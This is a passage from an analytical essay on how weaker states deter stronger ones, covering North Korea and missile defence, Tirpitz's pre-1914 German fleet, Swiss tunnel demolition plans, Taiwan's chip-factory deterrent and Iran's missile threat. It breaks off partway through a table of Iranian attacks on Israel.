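North Korea has since tried to make its force harder to destroy. Kim announced a list of new weapons at a party congress and, according to CNAS, had met most of its goals by 2022. In September 2022 the country adopted a law under which its forces would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered their command. Gallois had wanted automatic retaliation for France too. From 2023 North Korea tested long-range solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire at much shorter notice than missiles that need fuelling first. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated in 2025 that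 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

In June 2026 Hoell described the build-up as rapid and counted North Korea among the nuclear challengers the United States might have to face at the same time. North Korea has also had a mutual defence treaty with Russia since 2024. By late 2026 the United States had twice attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but had not attacked North Korea. In tests up to 2025 North Korea fired its longest-range missiles steeply upwards rather than across the Pacific, so outsiders cannot be sure that a warhead would survive re-entry on the way to an American city. Before ordering an attack, an American president would have to be very confident that it would not survive.

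### Missile defence

The United States has tried to reduce the danger by building defences against a small number of missiles. When President George W. Bush ordered their deployment in December 2002, supporters argued that without them a state such as North Korea could prevent the United States from acting abroad by threatening American cities. Powell used his model of crises to work out how much the defences would help.

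A defence does not stop the enemy from firing, but it reduces the expected damage. If it stops a share e of incoming warheads, a nuclear attack that would have cost n costs (1 − e) × n on average. The defended state then behaves as if its resolve were

R = (w + a) / (w + (1 − e) × n)

where w and a are again the value of prevailing and the cost of giving way. The table applies this to the strong state in the earlier example, whose opponent had a resolve of 80 percent.

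| Share of warheads stopped | Strong state's resolve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 80% |

With these numbers, the defence has to stop 97.5 percent of warheads before the strong state's resolve matches that of a regime fighting for survival. Likewise, in Powell's model, defences that are only moderately good hardly raise the chance that the United States will intervene or that its opponent will back down. The official goal at the time was 95 percent effectiveness against a small attack. Perry expected the system to reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years, but much less in real use.

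Powell also finds that defences make the defended country more likely to be hit. Without them, the United States gives way early to an opponent that clearly has more at stake, so the risk of war stays small. Defences lead it to hold out longer, which makes it less clear which side is more resolved, and both sides run greater risks. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a crisis is 1 percent without a defence. If a defence that stops half the warheads leads the government to press on until that chance is 3 percent, the chance of being struck rises to 1.5 percent. In Powell's model, the chance of being struck keeps rising as the defence improves, and begins to fall only once the defence is very good.

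This happens even when leaders know how well the system works. They accept more danger because they expect to get more of what they want. Powell calculates that they do better on average, so a government could reasonably choose to build the defence. It would gain freedom of action, but its own cities would be at higher risk. The more determined the opponent, the better the defence must be before the risk begins to fall.

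Powell treats the opponent's arsenal as fixed, but a weak state can build more missiles. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If it fired four at each incoming missile and their failures were unrelated, it would stop about 96 percent of them, but it would run out after 11 missiles. Against 22 missiles, it could fire only two at each and would stop about 80 percent. In the table, that drop cuts the strong state's resolve from more than 60 percent to about 24 percent, even before counting the greater damage that 22 missiles could do. Interceptors that share a design flaw would fail together, which would lower both interception rates.

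## Germany's battle fleet before 1914

Before the First World War, Germany tried to deter Britain with battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office from 1897, devised the plan. Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), in 1914-1918-online, describes the fleet as a deterrent that was also meant to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Battleships, unlike missiles, favoured the stronger side, because each new British battleship made the German ones less dangerous.

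### The risk theory

The German parliament passed Tirpitz's first Navy Law in 1898. In 1900 it passed a second, which roughly doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships: two flagships, four squadrons of eight, and four in reserve. British warships had recently seized German steamers off Africa during the Boer War, and public anger over the seizures helped the bill pass.

Tirpitz's office argued in a memorandum, quoted in English in Hurd's *The German Fleet* (1915), that Germany needed a fleet so strong that fighting it would endanger even the greatest naval power's "position in the world". The fleet did not need to equal that power's, because a power with worldwide commitments could seldom concentrate all its ships against Germany. Even if it did so and won, it would lose too many ships to feel secure afterwards. This became known as the risk theory. The rivals who would threaten a weakened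 Britain were France and Russia, allies since the early 1890s.

The theory was plausible in 1900 because Britain had few ships to spare. Its policy, the "two-power standard", was to keep a fleet at least as large as the next two largest combined. By Hurd's count for the late 1890s, Britain had 54 battleships, France 29, Russia 15 and Germany 14. Britain could lose only ten before France and Russia together drew level. If a German fleet sank 15 British battleships while losing all its own, Britain would have 39 left against 44 for France and Russia.

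British officials later used much the same argument about the Soviet Union, but they were also threatening its cities. German battleships could do little to British cities, so Tirpitz's threat depended almost entirely on what France and Russia might do to Britain after a battle.

According to *The "Risk Fleet"*, a Naval Office draft of February 1900 published by German History in Documents and Images, the German battle fleet was one-third as strong as the British under the first law and was meant to be two-thirds as strong under the second. The Naval Office expected Britain to have trouble staying further ahead, because by 1920 the British would have to replace old ships with nearly three times the tonnage of the whole German fleet under the first law. The office also counted on British difficulties in recruiting sailors and on better German training. It did not allow for Britain spending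 much more or bringing ships home from distant stations.

The two-to-three ratio did not fit Tirpitz's earlier work. In 1894 he had concluded that an attacking fleet needed to be one-third larger than the defending one. The historian Volker Berghahn suggests that Tirpitz inverted this rule and reasoned that a defender had a fair chance with one-third fewer ships. But the two statements are not equivalent. Against 60 German ships, Britain would need only 80 to be one-third larger. At a ratio of two to three it would have 90, so by Tirpitz's 1894 rule the German fleet would lose or have to stay in port.

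Britain might not need to attack the German fleet. Leo von Caprivi, then chancellor, told the German parliament in 1893 that a western naval power would probably close the exits from the North Sea instead of blockading the German coast. In 1897 Tirpitz himself noted that France could cut off most of Germany's imports in the Channel and north of Britain while the German fleet waited at home, but he added that this was not his business.

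### The danger zone

The Germans expected to pass through a "danger zone", a period in which the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. On the figures above, a fleet that could sink three British battleships would not deter Britain, but one that could sink 15 might. As the fleet grew from the first size to the second, Britain would lose more ships the longer it waited to attack, so a government that was going to attack had a reason to do it soon. In 1905 Tirpitz considered announcing a fleet of 50 to 60 battleships, but he thought Britain might respond with a preventive attack. He asked for smaller increases instead, in 1906, 1908 and 1912.

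In 1807 the British bombarded Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon, and many Germans feared they would do the same to the German fleet at Kiel. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy from October 1904, encouraged the fear. He told a journalist that he had proposed to King Edward VII that Britain seize the German fleet, and that the king had replied that he must be mad. The navy minister, Lord Selborne, thought Fisher meant it, but historians have found no sign in the Admiralty's records that anyone planned such an attack. In the autumn of 1904 several British newspapers with links to Fisher also called for the destruction of the German fleet.

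German leaders took talk of a British attack seriously. On Christmas Eve 1904 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans believed Britain meant to attack. Kaiser Wilhelm II had his staffs study the occupation of Denmark, to keep British ships out of the Baltic. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior British navy minister, said publicly that the Royal Navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared.

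Fisher seems to have intended all this to deter Germany, the weaker side, and it may have worked. According to a memorandum by Friedrich von Holstein, a senior German diplomat, the Kaiser gave way in a dispute with France over Morocco early in 1906 partly because the German navy was not ready for war. At this stage the fleet could not protect Germany, and it gave the Kaiser something more to lose.

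### Britain settles with Germany's expected helpers

The risk theory depended on France and Russia remaining hostile to Britain. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial quarrels with France in the Entente Cordiale of 1904 and reached a similar agreement with Russia in 1907. The Japanese destroyed most of Russia's Baltic Fleet at Tsushima in May 1905.

The inequality's extra term for rivals shows how much Britain's relations with them mattered. A fleet under attack would certainly fight, so s and c are both 1, and suppose that Britain is sure to win. Suppose also that Britain values the ships it would lose at 10, the harm if France and Russia exploited its weakness (G) at 100, and the defeat of Germany at 30. If the chance that they would do so (q) is 50 percent, Britain's expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, which exceeds the gain of 30, so it holds back. If friendlier relations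 reduce q to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 20, and the same German fleet no longer deters Britain.

In a memorandum of January 1906, Fisher's Admiralty observed that the Russian navy had "ceased to exist" and proposed a defensive alliance with France. It argued that Britain could then build against Germany alone, because "there is no longer a second Power which we need to fear". The government did not make the alliance, but relations with France grew closer. By 1912 Britain had accepted responsibility for France's Atlantic coast, while the French navy concentrated in the Mediterranean. This undermined Tirpitz's other assumption, that Britain could not gather its ships in the North Sea.

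Tirpitz based his deterrent on the French and Russian navies, which may have threatened Britain less than he supposed even in 1900. The British Admiralty already expected to beat them. Matthew Seligmann, in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, quotes British naval attachés who thought poorly of both. Russia's Black Sea Fleet was laid up for eight months a year, and each new French minister tended to cancel his predecessor's building plans. The two navies also did not want to fight alongside each other.

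Historians disagree about whether the German fleet brought about these agreements. In the older view, which Andreas Rose disputes in *Between Empire and Continent*, German shipbuilding forced Britain to abandon its isolation. Keith Wilson and Keith Neilson argue that Britain mainly wanted to protect its empire, above all India, from Russia. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert attribute British naval policy more to shortage of money, new technology and worldwide commitments than to Germany. Rose thinks imperial and European worries were inseparable, and gives more weight than most historians to the press and party politics.

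The dates count against the older view in its simple form. Bönker finds that Germany became a primary concern of British naval policy only well after 1906, when Britain already had agreements with Japan and France. But Seligmann's evidence suggests that the Admiralty was free to turn its attention to Germany earlier, and Fisher was privately urging friendship with France against Germany by 1901. The German fleet probably did more to hold the new friendships together than to create them. If so, Britain removed the main part of Tirpitz's threat largely for reasons that were unrelated to him and that he could neither foresee nor prevent.

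### The dreadnought race

Britain could also outbuild Germany. Between 1897 and 1904 it laid down 62 armoured ships to Germany's 21, according to Hurd. Hurd was a journalist close to Fisher, so his figures are more useful than his opinions about German motives. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It made older battleships obsolescent, including most of Britain's own. In principle this gave Germany a chance to catch up, but German designers needed time to respond, and German yards laid down no battleships between the summer of 1905 and July 1907.

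Tirpitz then sped up construction with the law of 1908, under which Germany would begin four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. That winter the Admiralty heard that German yards had received orders ahead of the published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and now feared 17 or even 21, against 18 British ones. The public demanded eight new ships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". After months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large programme, and the government raised taxes to pay for its spending.

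Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the intelligence reports were accurate but that the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion from them. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, saying he did it to get a better price. Neither ship entered service early, because armour arrived late and the navy kept changing designs. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts. The British had prepared for about twice as many because they relied on what German yards and gun factories seemed able to build rather than on Tirpitz's assurances.

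The two governments discussed limiting their fleets several times, most famously when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. The year before, Tirpitz had spoken of a ratio of two German capital ships to three British. Britain wanted to keep a clear lead while spending less, and neither government would accept an agreement that left it worse off.

When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. That was 58 percent of the British total, four ships short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. Germany had clearly lost the race, but it had come close enough to its target that the shortage of ships cannot fully explain what followed.

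### August 1914

Britain declared war on 4 August, after Germany invaded Belgium. Bönker judges that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, though it affected how the British saw the invasion. The fleet had also made it more dangerous for Britain to stay out. Germany already had the world's second-largest navy, and if it defeated France it could also control the coast opposite England. Restraint no longer left Britain, the stronger side, tolerably safe, so the fifth condition was not met.

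The fleet then failed to do the damage Germany had threatened. German planners had assumed that the British would attack at once. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes Tirpitz's prediction that the Admiralty and the British government would press for a battle as soon as possible, giving Germany a chance to fight near its island base of Heligoland. But according to 1914-1918-online, Britain had turned away from the idea of a decisive battle by the end of 1912. It instead blockaded Germany from a distance, much as Caprivi had expected. The German fleet was too weak to break the blockade and stayed mainly on the defensive. Tirpitz's battleships could inflict their damage only if the British came within reach, unlike missiles, which can reach a city whatever the enemy's navy does.

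### Plan or pretext

The flaws in the theory are so plain that historians have asked whether Tirpitz believed it. He had other reasons to want ships: his career depended on them, and in the 1890s he had recommended naval expansion as a way to counter the growth of the Social Democrats. Eckart Kehr, writing between the wars, argued that Germany's ruling classes wanted successes abroad without risking a war that might end their rule, and a fleet that would win concessions without fighting suited them. Paul Kennedy thinks Tirpitz probably meant to build a larger fleet than Britain's in the end. That aim would make military sense of the plan, but only if Britain had done nothing in response while he built the ships.

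The building programme fits Kennedy's suspicion, or at least a wish for a permanent fleet. Building three large ships a year and replacing each after 20 years would give Germany a fleet of 60 that could be renewed with little interference from parliament. Tirpitz also kept building after Britain's agreements with France and Russia had removed the reason he had given for needing only an inferior fleet. A sincere believer might have answered that Germany could now expect less help from others, so its own ships had to be able to do more damage. In the example above, once q has fallen to 10 percent, that damage has to more than double. But this argument would justify more ships whatever Britain did, so the later laws don't show whether Tirpitz believed it. In *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) blamed German politicians for the 1911 crisis, the only real one he saw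 in relations with Britain.

### Answering a threat before it is ready

A stronger state that sees a threat being built can act before it is complete. Britain outbuilt the German fleet and settled disputes with its other rivals, and some British officials talked of striking early.

Outbuilding Germany worked because battleships fight other battleships. It would have done much less for the Soviet Union against French submarines. Settling with other rivals works only against a threat that depends on those rivals, and it requires concessions, such as Britain's acceptance of French predominance in Morocco. Striking early is most tempting when the weapons are few and easy to find, but it exchanges a possible future danger for a certain war. Britain had little reason to strike early because it could outbuild Germany and settle with its other rivals.

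Tirpitz's method gave Britain plenty of time to respond, because he needed about twenty years and had to publish his programme in laws that the Admiralty could read. A state that builds its deterrent faster spends less time in the danger zone. Secrecy may not help, since in 1909 the mere suspicion of secret building led Britain to prepare for twice as many ships as Germany had.

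## Switzerland and Taiwan: threatening to destroy what the attacker wants

Tirpitz hoped to make victory over Germany too damaging for Britain. A weak state can also make its own defeat less rewarding by threatening to destroy what the attacker wants. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the railway tunnels that linked Germany with Italy. Since 2021, some American strategists have urged Taiwan to prepare to disable its chip factories if China invades. Neither plan requires weapons that can reach the attacker's territory.

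### A smaller prize

Let h be the share of the prize that the defender can destroy, and d the chance that it does so before the attacker takes control. The attacker then holds back when

s × c × D > p × V × (1 − d × h)

In the earlier example, an attacker sure of winning a prize worth 10 would not be deterred by damage of 8, even if retaliation was certain. The same certain retaliation would deter an attacker who expected the defender to demolish enough of the prize to reduce its value below 8.

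| Share of the prize the defender can destroy | Chance that it does so | What is left for the attacker, on average | Chance of retaliation needed if D is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 30% | 100% | 7 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5 | 69% |
| 90% | 100% | 1 | 12.5% |

If the defender would destroy most of what the attacker wants, a small D is enough to deter an invasion. D might be no more than the soldiers and equipment the attacker would lose in the invasion. But if the attacker mainly wants something explosives cannot destroy, such as territory or national unity, h is small and the defender gains little from the threat.

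An attacker that trades with the defender may already benefit from the asset in peacetime. Demolition would then take away something the attacker already has, which adds to the damage it suffers. Suppose a state gets a benefit worth 12 from using a neighbour's railway and would gain 10 in other ways by conquering the neighbour. If demolition is more than 83 percent likely, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so conquest is not worth it even without any other retaliation.

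Blowing up a tunnel is less suicidal than bombing a nuclear power's cities, so the threat is easier to believe. Ellsberg's problem remains, though, because a defeated people would still need its railways and factories to make a living under occupation. The defender must also decide before the enemy captures the charges, which could happen in the first hours, when a government knows least about what is happening.

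### The Alpine tunnels

The fall of France in June 1940 left Switzerland almost surrounded by Germany, Italy and land they controlled. General Henri Guisan, who commanded the Swiss army, planned to respond to an invasion by holding the Alps and giving up most of the country, including the main cities. He presented the plan to the government on 12 July. The Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit* describes how he announced it later that month on the Rütli, a meadow famous in Swiss legend. The mountain redoubt, or *réduit*, included the Gotthard, the busier of the two Swiss rail routes to Italy.

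Italy produced only about a fifth of the coal it needed, and until that summer most of its imports came by sea. The British blockade then forced German coal onto the railways across the Alps. Switzerland carried 12 percent of Italy's coal imports in 1938 and 51 percent in 1941. The main alternative was the Brenner line through Austria, which also had to carry most of the weapons.

On 9 June 1940 Karl Kobelt, a politician who would soon join the Swiss government, proposed wrecking the Gotthard line so badly that repairs would take weeks or months, which he thought would be a strong argument against an invasion. Five days later Gottlieb Duttweiler, a member of parliament and the founder of the Migros shops, suggested mining the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels along their entire length. According to his figures, reported in Tages-Anzeiger's *In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen* (2016), the Gotthard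 carried about 19,500 tonnes of coal a day and the Brenner could carry only a quarter as much. Duttweiler did not want the army to keep the charges entirely secret, because they could deter an attacker only if the attacker knew about them.

Guisan objected that the Axis powers wanted the railways intact and might threaten to invade if the Swiss mined them. This resembles the danger zone that Tirpitz feared, since an attacker who values an asset has a reason to seize it before the charges are ready. Duttweiler's plan would also have taken two years and cost 59 million francs, and Britain refused to supply the explosives. The army rejected the plan and did not mine any part of the tunnels until the summer of 1942.

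German officials seem to have believed much earlier that the tunnels were at risk. On 8 October 1940 Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior civil servant in the German foreign ministry and a former envoy in Bern, wrote to the foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. He said the Swiss could not seriously resist an attack but would "probably blow up the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels after all". Tages-Anzeiger takes this letter as a sign that Duttweiler's idea had reached Hitler, although Weizsäcker addressed it to Ribbentrop.

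The Swiss could not safely use the tunnels to extract concessions. In June 1940 Germany's chief trade negotiator, Hans Richard Hemmen, warned them that blocking transit would mean war. Coal trains kept running until early 1945. The Swiss threat to destroy the tunnels therefore had one clear trigger, an invasion, and Germany could use the railway as long as it did not invade.

### Why Germany did not invade

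German staff officers drafted eight plans for invading Switzerland, generally known as Operation Tannenbaum, between 25 June and 17 October 1940. Six of them required between 9 and 11.5 divisions. The planning stopped in November. The historian Klaus Urner argued that Hitler wanted to invade in late June, but Farquet (2022), in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, thinks Urner read too much into scarce sources.

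In the 1980s and 1990s, Swiss historians argued mainly about whether the army had deterred Germany. Farquet finds little sign that it did. In July 1940 the government sent home about two-thirds of its 450,000 soldiers, as Germany wanted, and German planners thought they could overcome the redoubt with a siege. He sees the redoubt partly as a way to appease Germany while appearing to prepare for resistance. It also served as a warning to Germany about the railway, since the remaining troops were close to the Gotthard.

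Other historians have emphasized Switzerland's financial role. Hans Ulrich Jost argued in 1998 that the Swiss financial centre was the key to the country's survival. The Bergier commission, which the Swiss government appointed to investigate economic relations with Nazi Germany, published 25 volumes in 2001 and 2002. According to Farquet, the volumes gave the false impression that finance was the crucial part of those relations, although the commission never said so. The volumes differ on whether economic ties deterred Germany, and the commission's final report left the question open.

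The timing counts against the financial explanation. Between June and October 1940, while German officers were writing the invasion plans, Germany's central bank sold no gold in Switzerland. Large sales to the Swiss National Bank began a year later. On 9 August Switzerland signed a trade agreement that included a credit of 124 million francs for German purchases, yet German officers produced new invasion plans on 8 and 12 August. The best evidence for the financial explanation is a remark by Emil Puhl, vice-president of the German central bank, that the freely convertible franc was a reason to leave Switzerland free. But the remark is second-hand and dates from November, when the planning was ending. The directors of the Swiss National Bank first claimed after the war, when they had to justify their gold purchases to the Allies, that the purchases had protected the country.

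Farquet gives most weight to German strategy. Hitler was concentrating on Britain and then on the Soviet Union, and occupying Switzerland's mountains would have required many troops. Italy also preferred a buffer state to a longer border with Germany. His third reason is transit, which he considers Switzerland's strongest source of leverage.

Transit through its tunnels protected Switzerland only because an invasion was likely to interrupt it. If Germany could have captured the tunnels intact, their value would have been a reason to attack. An invasion also threatened the franc's usefulness to Germany, even without explosives. Foreign sellers accepted the franc because it belonged to a neutral country, and they would have had much less reason to accept it once Germany controlled the Swiss National Bank.

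Weizsäcker's letter is good evidence that at least one senior German official expected demolition and saw it as a reason not to attack. No known document shows Hitler or the army command changing course because of it, and staff officers drafted another plan nine days after he wrote. Farquet regards the summer of 1940 as the only time in the war when Germany posed a real military threat to Switzerland. If so, the Swiss army laid its charges after the main danger had passed, and deterrence in 1940 depended on the German belief that the Swiss would find a way to wreck the line. That belief probably strengthened an already strong case for leaving Switzerland alone.

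### The silicon shield and the broken nest

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023). The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, used a broader definition, logic chips below 10 nanometres, and estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity in 2022, with South Korea holding the rest. TSMC also makes most of the processors used for artificial intelligence, so chip supply could also be a source of leverage over an AI leader.

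The journalist Craig Addison wrote in 2000 that a "silicon shield" protected Taiwan. His argument, as McKinney (2024) explains in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, was that Taiwan's chips, like Kuwait's oil, were so important that the United States would fight to protect them. By 2021 China depended on Taiwan's chip factories too, so fear of damaging them might also deter Beijing.

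McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own semiconductor plants. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. They argued that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. If denial was failing, they argued, Taiwan and the United States would have to rely more on punishment, preferably without threatening a war between great powers.

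Under their plan, Taiwan would announce that it would never let an enemy take its chip industry. It might install an automatic mechanism to destroy TSMC's plants once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers who run the plants and agree in advance to stop exporting chips to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland. As a precedent, the proposal cites Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany.

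The silicon shield and the broken nest conflict in one respect. The shield attracts American help because the factories are worth saving. If Taiwan is going to destroy them in the first hours of an invasion, the United States has one less reason to fight.

### How much chips matter to Beijing

Critics point out that the Chinese government wanted Taiwan long before anyone made semiconductors there, and conclude that the fate of the factories would not affect a decision to invade. McKinney replies that China has held back for 75 years because it stood to lose more than it would gain, and that chips are now part of both the potential losses and the potential gains. McKinney cites two commentators as evidence that some Chinese analysts think this way: the economist Chen Wenling, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC, and a columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a potential "springboard"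 for the Chinese economy. McKinney admits that these examples may not settle the matter.

The critics are right that destroying Taiwan's chip industry might leave most of what China wants. If Chinese leaders value Taiwan at 100 and the industry accounts for 10 of that, they would still have 90 without it. The stronger deterrent is the damage to China's own economy. In 2020 China made only 6 percent of the chips it used, and McKinney and Harris expected its high-tech industries to stop working in the middle of a war, with effects lasting for years. They thought this would alarm a Communist Party that bases its legitimacy on growth and stability.

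McKinney and Harris did not think the chip threat would be enough. They also wanted China to expect guerrilla resistance in Taiwan, economic sanctions, and American approval for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the United States would make restraint easier for Beijing by stating that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. This assurance meets the fifth condition better than most versions of punishment do, because it tries to reassure the stronger side. By 2024 McKinney was describing the contribution of chips to deterrence as marginal and hard to measure.

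McKinney expects American limits on chip exports to China to weaken Taiwan's threat as Chinese firms develop substitutes, because a country that cannot buy the best chips in peacetime loses less when war cuts off the supply. But if those firms fail, seizing TSMC might look like China's only way to catch up, and Taiwan would have more reason to convince Beijing that China could never capture the plants in working order.

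### The harm to Taiwan and its friends

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said in May 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would already have caused enormous economic damage, and that Flournoy's objection implied buying chips from a Taiwan under Chinese occupation. McKinney and Harris thought that destroying TSMC would hurt the Taiwanese far less than a war between the United States and China around their island.

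This comparison may persuade an American strategist more than a Taiwanese president. Once Taiwan was losing, its government would have to choose between an occupation with its main industry intact and one without it. It might prefer to keep the factories, to preserve people's livelihoods or to have something to offer in negotiations. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, an article in The National Interest, also objects that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, so demolition would weaken the defence. It recommends a chip embargo on China instead.

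An automatic trigger would take the decision away from a wavering president, but someone would still have to define what counts as an invasion. China might begin with a blockade or by seizing a small outlying island, and a trigger that reacted to either could ruin Taiwan before a landing that might never happen. If the trigger waited for troops to reach the factories, it might act too late.

Taiwanese officials mostly rejected the idea. In October 2022 the island's security chief said there was no need to blow up TSMC, because China could not run the plants without foreign parts. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations argued similarly in 2023. On this view the factories resemble the Swiss franc, since conquest alone would destroy most of their value. McKinney, however, thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they did with an older generation of chipmaking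 machines.

In May 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". By then, according to the SOAS China Institute, a Chinese disinformation campaign was presenting the proposal as an American plot, usually without mentioning that it was meant for a Chinese invasion. Some Americans did endorse demolition. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated to run Pentagon policy, wrote that month that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", DatacenterDynamics reports. If the threat seems to be Washington's, it is less credible coming from Taipei and gives Taiwanese voters a reason to distrust their main protector.

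### Factories abroad

TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Congress provided $52.7 billion in 2022 to encourage chipmaking in the United States. In 2025 TSMC said that about 30 percent of its capacity for the most advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2024 that Taiwan's share of global capacity for chips below 10 nanometres would fall to 47 percent by 2032, while the American share would rise from zero to 28 percent.

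Making chips in Arizona weakens the silicon shield, because the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan falls. But it may make the broken nest threat more credible. The more chips Taiwan's friends can make elsewhere, the less demolishing Taiwan's chip plants would hurt them, and the less they would press Taipei not to do it. China would not necessarily suffer less, since the United States could refuse to sell it the Arizona chips. The threat would weaken more if Chinese factories could replace TSMC's products.

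### Switching the machines off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, could remotely disable those in Taiwan. The Dutch government had rehearsed this. Soon afterwards, Taiwan's new technology minister suggested that a shutdown command could be sent over the internet. McKinney reads these statements as signs that Taiwan and the Netherlands had adopted a modified version of the original proposal. This reading is generous, since it rests on a few remarks and neither government announced such a policy.

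A remote shutdown would be quicker and cleaner than explosives, and a president in Taipei would not have to give the order alone. McKinney thinks Dutch involvement makes the threat more credible. However, the command would have to reach the machines, and China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before it invaded. McKinney thinks Taiwan's satellite links are too easy to jam to be a substitute. Engineers could design the machines to stop whenever they lost contact with the Netherlands, but then an earthquake or a carelessly dropped anchor might shut down much of the world's chip production.

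## Iran: a threat that did not prevent attack

Iran has carried out most of its threats, unlike Switzerland and Taiwan, which have never had to. For years its leaders relied on missiles, allied armed groups, Iran's position beside the Strait of Hormuz and the option of building a nuclear weapon to deter a large attack. Israel attacked in June 2025, with American help near the end, and Israel and the United States attacked together on 28 February 2026. Iran then disrupted much of the world's oil trade. The threat did not prevent the war, but the damage may still have limited what the attackers could gain from it.

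### What Iran threatened

Iran could not keep American or Israeli aircraft out of its airspace, so it relied mainly on the threat of retaliation. In 2022 General Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander in the region, said Iran had more than 3,000 ballistic missiles. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran finances and supplies, had perhaps 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles just across Israel's northern border. Allied militias in Iraq and the Houthi movement in Yemen could attack American bases and merchant ships.

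Iran also lies along the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passes through it, according to Legis1's summary of a report to the US Congress. Closing the strait would raise fuel prices everywhere, including in the United States. It would also endanger Iran's own oil exports, so opponents had reason to doubt that Iran would do it.

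The nuclear threat was less direct. Under a 2015 agreement Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. From 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of this material, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further, but had not built one. Analysts call this nuclear hedging, or a threshold strategy. A government gets close enough to a bomb to make its enemies cautious, and hopes to avoid the sanctions or attacks that building one might bring. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran would have to change its doctrine if an enemy threatened its existence.

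Several episodes suggested that Iran's threat was enough to deter an American attack on its territory. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and Trump approved a strike in response but called it off. That September, drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly cut the country's output by about half. Washington blamed Iran but did not bomb it. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired missiles at a base in Iraq and injured more than 100 American soldiers, and Trump again did not strike back. Eveleth (2026), in *How Iran's Deterrence Collapsed Ahead of the War*, writes that as late as 2022 Iran seemed to be consolidating its position, with organised allies in four places and a rapidly improving missile programme.

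These episodes were weaker evidence of deterrence than they looked. Trump had declined to escalate over the loss of a drone, an attack on a Saudi oil plant and some injuries, none of which he badly needed to avenge. He had also killed Soleimani, one of the most powerful men in Iran, despite the threats Iran could make. Nobody had tested whether Iran could deter a government that wanted a war and thought it could win with little damage to itself.

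### How the threat lost force

Hezbollah began firing into northern Israel in October 2023, the day after the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time after Israel bombed the Iranian embassy compound in Damascus on 1 April 2024 and killed two Iranian generals. The figures below come mostly from the Israeli military.

| Date | What Iran launched at Israel | Result |
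|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles | Israel and its partners stopped about 99% |
| October 2024 | About 180 to 200 ballistic missiles | Israel and the United States stopped most, but more than 30 hit one air base |
| June 2025 | About 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones | Israel reported stopping 86% of the missiles; about 30 people died |

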